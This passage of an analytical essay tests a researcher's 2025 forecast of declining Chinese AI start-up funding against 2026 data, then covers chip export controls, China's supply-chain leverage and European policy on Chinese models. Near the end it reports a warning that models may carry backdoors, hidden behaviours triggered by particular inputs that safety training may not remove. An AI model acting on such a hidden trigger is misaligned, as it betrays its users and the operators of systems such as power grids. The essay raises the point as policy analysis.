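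The BBC's *UK will not be able to resist China's tech dominance* took the opposite view of DeepSeek's rise: "This is not an accident. This is policy." It said that Chinese universities produce more than 6,000 doctorates a month in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, against 2,000 to 3,000 in the United States. In July, the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) quoted a Professor Wu whose view was closer to Groenewegen-Lau's. Wu said that DeepSeek was not a state-led project and that private firms increasingly drove advanced technology.

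These views are compatible, because the state can pay to train engineers while a private investor pays to employ them. But Groenewegen-Lau's concession weakens his headline. If the policies that produce the engineers still work, the only part of the innovation model that was weakening was the way start-ups raise money.

His evidence for the group is also thin. He names a source of finance for only one of the six, DeepSeek. All six became famous because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often start-ups succeed with or without state money.

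DeepSeek did without guidance funds, as he says, but it also did without venture capital, which is another reason it is an awkward example. If a leading laboratory can arise with neither, falling venture capital is a poor guide to how many such laboratories China will have.

He could reply that very few founders own a hedge fund. DeepSeek eventually outgrew this source of money. Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, relays a report that Liang changed his mind about outside investors after the American developer Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026. Liang reportedly concluded that matching it would take far more data and computing power than he could pay for alone. Groenewegen-Lau was therefore right that China could not rely on more companies being financed like DeepSeek, but he did not expect DeepSeek and its rivals to find other investors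 so easily.

### The forecast after 2025

Funding data at first supported his argument. Chinese start-ups raised 6.2 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2025, according to Crunchbase figures on CryptoRank, down from a year earlier and far below the levels of 2022 and 2023. But CryptoRank's *Asian Startup Funding Fell In 2025 But Rose In Q4* reports that fourth-quarter funding across Asia was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, helped by large Chinese deals in electric vehicles, autonomous driving and AI.

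Growth then accelerated. Zoe Shi, a partner at KPMG China, said in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) that numbers had returned in the first half of 2026 to levels last seen in 2022, and named AI as a major driver. AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan (44.7 billion dollars) in those six months, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). DeepSeek's first round alone equals a sixth of that total. The total also exceeds the 33 billion dollars that all Chinese start-ups raised in 2024, but it comes from ITjuzi, a Chinese database that probably counts more deals than Crunchbase does, so the real increase may be smaller.

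The number of new unicorns also rose. Sina Finance's *《2026全球独角兽榜》重磅发布* (2026) carried Hurun's latest index, which lists 80 new Chinese unicorns, more than twice as many as the year before. Most of Hurun's valuations are as of 1 January 2026, so most of these companies reached a billion dollars in the year of his forecast. The total number of Chinese unicorns rose from 343 to 381. The forecast was therefore wrong whether he meant new unicorns or all of them.

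Compare the Cloud's *173 Companies Became Unicorns in 2026*, which draws on the Crunchbase and PitchBook databases, lists 25 new Chinese unicorns by about August, already more than Crunchbase's 17 for all of 2024. However, China had hardly gained on the United States.

| New unicorns | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurun, 2023 (South China Morning Post) | 56 | 70 | 80% |
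| Hurun, 2026 index (Sina Finance) | 80 | 156 | 51% |
| Crunchbase, 2023 (CryptoRank) | 29 | 42 | 69% |
| Crunchbase, 2024 (CryptoRank) | 17 | 65 | 26% |
| Crunchbase and PitchBook, 2026 to about August (Compare the Cloud) | 25 | 102 | 25% |

China's share in both series is well below its 2023 level. The numbers would support him if he had predicted only that China would fall behind the United States in creating valuable start-ups.

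Investors also found new ways to sell their shares. Hurun counted 26 Chinese unicorns that went public, up from 19 the year before and the most in five years. The model developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by mid-June their market values were 95 billion and 17.7 billion dollars. The chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai. Groenewegen-Lau's comment gave the loss of New York as a place to list as a main reason for the decline. Hong Kong, where foreigners can buy shares freely, has replaced at least part of what New York offered.

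He wanted Beijing to "dial down its techno-nationalism", meaning its state-led approach to technology, and return to a more open and international investment climate, though he saw no reason to expect it. Beijing did not change course. In its work report for 2026, the government still wanted state funds to take the lead as patient investors, and the Manus case shows that Beijing had barely relaxed about foreign buyers. The number of unicorns grew even though the state control he blamed for the decline remained, so that control cannot have been as decisive as he thought.

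Large private companies provided much of the new money. Tencent has more than a third of the partnership that holds most of the outside investors' shares from DeepSeek's first funding round. CATL and an affiliated fund have about 17 per cent, and the internet companies NetEase and JD.com have about 10 per cent each. Venture capital firms hold most of the rest. In his comment, Groenewegen-Lau considers foreign investors, private venture capital and the state, but not the possibility that companies that succeeded in earlier booms would fund the next one. Tencent, one of his first-generation companies, did so on a large scale, which fits his belief in private capital better than his pessimism about it.

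Dina offers another explanation, that American pressure is driving the boom instead of slowing it. The main evidence is DeepSeek's decision to raise money, but the report of that decision points to competition from a stronger American model at least as much as to export controls.

The boom may not last. Investors told Yicai Global that start-ups now set the price and give them as little as three days to accept it. Some companies are pursuing two or three funding rounds at once, although their business has hardly changed. Several of the investors called this a healthy bubble. If it bursts, the number of new unicorns will probably fall again, as it did around the world after 2021. Such a fall would not prove Groenewegen-Lau right, because he predicted a decline caused by too much state control, not by private investors overpaying.

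## What he implies for US–China competition and for Europe

Groenewegen-Lau ends his DeepSeek comment with advice to Beijing. He has addressed Western governments in the 2024 brief, his testimony on biotechnology and several texts for European readers. He does not say in any of these texts whether the United States should keep its chip controls or whether Western companies should use Chinese AI models. Readers have to infer his views on both from what he writes about other technologies.

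### Self-reliance and the chip controls

In the 2024 brief, Groenewegen-Lau traces China's goal of self-reliance, the ability to master key technologies without foreign suppliers, to a speech on cybersecurity in April 2016 in which Xi Jinping called for it in core digital technologies. Critics of the US export controls often say that the controls drove China to seek self-reliance, but he notes that the speech came several years before US sanctions. His timing is right for the controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, although Washington had stopped Intel from supplying processors to some Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015.

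The chip controls therefore cannot have created the goal, but they gave Chinese companies a reason to share it. Before 2022, an AI developer in China could legally buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to try a weaker domestic one. In a 2024 MERICS brief on AI, Arcesati wrote that the party had long promoted domestic innovation, but that US policy now made self-reliance a necessity. Groenewegen-Lau's 2026 paper with Schindowski and Zenglein also supports this distinction, since it gives the controls as one reason Beijing concentrated its chip effort on a few companies.

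Lifting the controls would therefore probably not end the drive for self-reliance, though it might weaken companies' commitment to it. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 makes self-reliance a key goal and favours innovative domestic products in procurement, according to *Fragmented Europe* (2026), a report by ETNC, a network of European think tanks on China. Yet Arcesati (2026) writes in the report's chapter *EU* that Washington was making concessions to Beijing on technology at the time.

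Both sides of the debate over whether the controls slowed Chinese AI cite DeepSeek. Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that scarcity fosters innovation. American developers had so many chips that they felt little pressure to use them efficiently, while DeepSeek's engineers had to find cheaper ways to train a model. On this view, China will be even stronger once it can make advanced chips itself, because it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods.

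Lin and Heim at RAND disagreed. They wrote that American companies keep improving efficiency without any embargo, and that a shortage of chips limits how many experiments a company can run. If scarcity helped, start-ups with little computing power would lead the field, rather than companies that had spent more than 500 million dollars on AI chips. They also thought DeepSeek was a poor test of the controls, because its chips either predated the first rules or were allowed by a gap in them.

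*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that gap. The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. US officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip for China that exceeded only one limit. But Nvidia could slow the connections of a finished A100 by blowing tiny fuses built into it, and the H800 required only minor redesign. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but didn't fix it until October 2023. CSIS concluded that controls can slow Chinese efforts but not stop them.

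One detail in the CSIS report supports Brookings's view. Many of DeepSeek's technical improvements are ideal for chips that exchange data slowly, as the H800 does, so the restriction probably shaped the company's methods. But this does not mean that DeepSeek got further than it would have with unrestricted chips, and Liang Wenfeng called the embargo his main constraint. CSIS's conclusion has held up best so far. In November 2026, Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* cited estimates that the best Chinese models were still three to six months behind the American ones, with the gap closing. Nobody can observe how large the gap would be without the controls.

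### Leverage from cheap production

Groenewegen-Lau writes in the brief that China's leverage rests less on unique technology than on its "ability to produce large volumes quickly and cheaply". His examples are critical raw materials, solar panels, telecommunications equipment and the active ingredients of medicines. Western countries know how to make all of these, but replacing China as a supplier would be expensive. In his view, this is partly why Beijing holds on to its traditional industries, which keep China central to global supply chains and make it costly for other countries to cut ties.

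A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025 closely fits this description. According to Arcesati, the Dutch government seized control of the company from its Chinese owner, and Beijing responded by blocking shipments of finished chips from Nexperia's plants in China. Nexperia makes simple, older types of chips and sent 70 to 80 per cent of its wafers to China for processing, testing and packaging. European carmakers and their suppliers had to cut or suspend production.

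Arcesati also describes an exception, in which China was withholding knowledge that its competitors wanted. In July 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for several battery technologies, including the newest materials for one common type of lithium battery. China still has the leverage Groenewegen-Lau described in 2024, but it has added a second kind that depends on being ahead in technology. Chatham House's *‘China shock 2.0’ and Europe’s industrial future* (2026) combines the two, describing the threat to European industry as China's capacity to make high-technology products cheaply and at scale.

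The brief also claims that China's long-term plans leave only a limited role for foreign technology firms. Groenewegen-Lau found that Chinese policy writing describes the outside world as either a source of risk or a market for exports. He thought some foreign firms could still persuade local officials to accommodate them. He advised Western governments and companies to take the plans seriously and form their own strategies for reducing risk, even though China may never carry out the plans in full.

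Foreign drug companies have fared better than this suggests. In January 2026 the British company AstraZeneca said it would invest 15 billion dollars in research and production in China by 2030. Its Chinese staff is due to grow to 20,000, more than in the United States or Britain, although China accounts for only about 12 per cent of its sales. In MERICS's *AstraZeneca’s R&D bet makes China a pharma innovation hub*, Groenewegen-Lau said that multinationals found innovating in China attractive enough to risk alienating Western governments, and that US and European laws were "not (yet) having the intended impact". His 2024 claim may apply better to industries where China needs foreign partners less.

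### His advice to Europe

Groenewegen-Lau's advice to Europe varies by technology and is strictest on quantum technology. In a June 2024 comment, *Europe must end its quantum technology research with China*, he argued that the military uses were potentially so transformative that Europe had to exclude Chinese partners from publicly funded projects. His model was nuclear science, where Europeans work with Chinese partners on only a handful of experiments. He also wanted all European countries to require export permits for critical components of quantum computers. In a 2024 MERICS report on quantum technology, he and Hmaidi also wrote that disagreement over technical details and national commercial interests was undermining such restrictions. They urged Europe to do more to develop the technology as well as protect it.

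He is much more open to collaboration with China on biotechnology. He and Brown wrote in their MERICS report that it benefits European patients and companies, partly because Chinese state support lowers the cost of discovering drugs. But they noted that China supplied about 79 per cent of the EU's imports of antibiotic ingredients by volume in 2021. They advised Europe to screen investments carefully, secure its supply of critical goods and reconsider how it shares data, while staying open to Chinese talent, firms and investment. They also wanted Europe to become a better place to raise capital, since both Europe and China are weak in this area.

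Groenewegen-Lau's clearest warning about digital technology concerns NearLink, a short-range wireless standard that Huawei and other Chinese companies developed as an alternative to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. *From 5G to NearLink* presents it as Europe's possible next digital dependency and a potential second "Huawei moment", a reference to the mobile networks that European operators built with Huawei equipment before their governments judged it a security risk.

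He has not given similar advice on AI, though he remarked in the quantum comment that Europe was better placed in quantum technology than in AI. His arguments suggest judging a technology by how directly it serves military purposes and whether Europe could still replace the Chinese supplier later. AI does badly on both, so he would probably want more caution with AI than with biotechnology.

Europe has more influence over China's AI research than over its funding. MERICS (2024), in a report by his colleagues, counted nearly 37,000 AI-related papers co-written by Chinese and European researchers between 2017 and 2022. European investors joined only 3.7 per cent of investments in Chinese AI companies over the same period. The EU has since excluded Chinese organisations from large parts of Horizon Europe, its main research programme. He recommended the same method more narrowly, for quantum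 technology.

### The comparison with biotechnology

Two months after his DeepSeek comment, Groenewegen-Lau (2025) told the USCC in *How China's Biotech Is Changing Global Ecosystems* that many Chinese drug start-ups had licensed their discoveries to Western drug companies when venture capital ran short. Private funding for the sector fell to about 4.2 billion dollars in 2024, 28 per cent of its 2021 peak. Beijing also holds down drug prices, so sales at home could not pay for the most advanced treatments. The Western companies needed new products because patents on their older ones were about to expire. In 71 per cent of the 2024 deals, the drug had got no further than the first phase of human trials.

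He put the value of these deals at a record 41.5 billion dollars in 2024, 66 per cent more than the year before. Most of that money depends on whether the drugs succeed. According to his report with Brown, upfront payments to Chinese companies were estimated at just over 2.5 billion dollars that year, up to November. Licensing thus replaced only part of the lost venture capital.

He also explained his distrust of government guidance funds better in the testimony than in the DeepSeek comment. He called them a "poor replacement" for venture capital because they often require a company to create local jobs and tax revenue, and because they are less tolerant of failure. But he judged China's financial system as a whole "relatively effective" so far, and credited the stock exchanges in Shanghai and Hong Kong with letting companies list before they had revenue. In the April comment, he had mentioned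 only the loss of American listings. If he had considered Hong Kong then, he might have been less pessimistic about AI start-ups.

Chinese start-ups in AI and biotechnology faced the same shortage of venture capital, and both mostly improved on known ideas and sold the results cheaply. A survey he cites classed only 10.5 per cent of the drugs that China licensed out as the first of their kind. He also warned that US scrutiny of licensing deals could force Chinese drug companies to accept deeper state ownership or look for other partners. In AI, Fortune (2026) reports that government-linked investors went from fewer than ten deals a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025, but it attributes the increase to a decade of Chinese policy, not to American pressure.

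The parallel fails in how products reach foreign customers. A Chinese drug needs large clinical trials and a regulator's approval before an American doctor can prescribe it, and a Western partner usually pays for the trials. DeepSeek needed no partner to put R1 online, but it earned nothing when someone downloaded the model and ran it elsewhere. When Chinese AI companies later needed more money, they raised it mainly in China. Beijing has also treated the two industries differently, making licensing deals with Western drug companies easier but acting against Meta's purchase of Manus.

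### Cheap models abroad

Chinese AI companies have gained many users, a success that venture capital and unicorn counts do not measure. In MERICS's *China's AI competition strategy*, Wendy Chang describes their strategy as spreading their models widely at very low prices. They build models that are good but not the best, make them cheap to run and let anyone download them. Since late 2025, users of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones. The seven best open-weight models are all Chinese. Some Silicon Valley companies use expensive American models for key decisions and Chinese ones for simpler work.

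When Groenewegen-Lau compared China and the United States in April 2025, Chinese start-ups were raising less than a fifth as much venture capital as American ones. Readers could not have predicted from his figures that Chinese models would overtake American ones in downloads by the end of the year. Sixth Tone had concluded from DeepSeek's rise that people in both countries too readily equate venture capital with innovation.

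But downloads are a poor measure of financial strength. Chang notes that Chinese developers often earn nothing from foreign use, because the companies that host the models keep the profits. Developers still have to fund their next models, which is why DeepSeek turned to investors in 2026. Foreign use may not do much for the Chinese economy either, since an American company that cuts its costs with a Chinese model keeps the savings. The Green European Journal article cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the country that gains most from a technology like electricity or AI is the one that spreads it most widely through its own economy.

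Cheap models partly fit Groenewegen-Lau's account of Chinese leverage. Chang warns that Europe may quickly come to depend on Chinese models as the basis for its own AI development, and that European talent may end up improving Chinese systems. Groenewegen-Lau had a similar worry about American dependence on medicines from China. In his testimony, he recommended expanding American production capacity while keeping scientific ties.

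China has less leverage through AI models than in his examples, because it can halt a shipment of antibiotics but cannot take back a model that a company has already downloaded. It could only stop developers from releasing new versions, and the old one would slowly fall behind. Its leverage grows, though, as companies build more of their software around Chinese models.

Europeans disagree about whether to accept this risk. The Economist argued that Europe should be pragmatic and use Chinese open models, which are nearly as good as American ones, cost much less and offer a fallback if the Trump administration cuts off access to American AI. Küsters replied in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, published by the Centre for European Policy, that a conflict over Taiwan could make Chinese suppliers just as unreliable. He warned that a model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour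 set off by a particular trigger, which safety training may not remove. He also cited findings that DeepSeek's model censors politically sensitive topics in 85 per cent of cases, and that R1 repeats more Chinese propaganda than ChatGPT does, even on lifestyle and culture.

Küsters's evidence on censorship is about Chinese models, while his evidence on backdoors shows only that a model from any country could have one. Censorship matters a good deal in a news service or a school, but very little in a program that sorts invoices. A backdoor would be most dangerous in a power grid or a factory, so it makes sense to keep Chinese models out of critical infrastructure first.

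Küsters wants Europe to use its own open models, such as those of the French company Mistral, and argues that small models trained for one task often beat large general ones in industry. Such a small model may be enough for a manufacturer that wants to classify fault reports. But according to Chang's ranking, a company that needs the strongest open-weight model it can run on its own machines would still have to choose a Chinese one.
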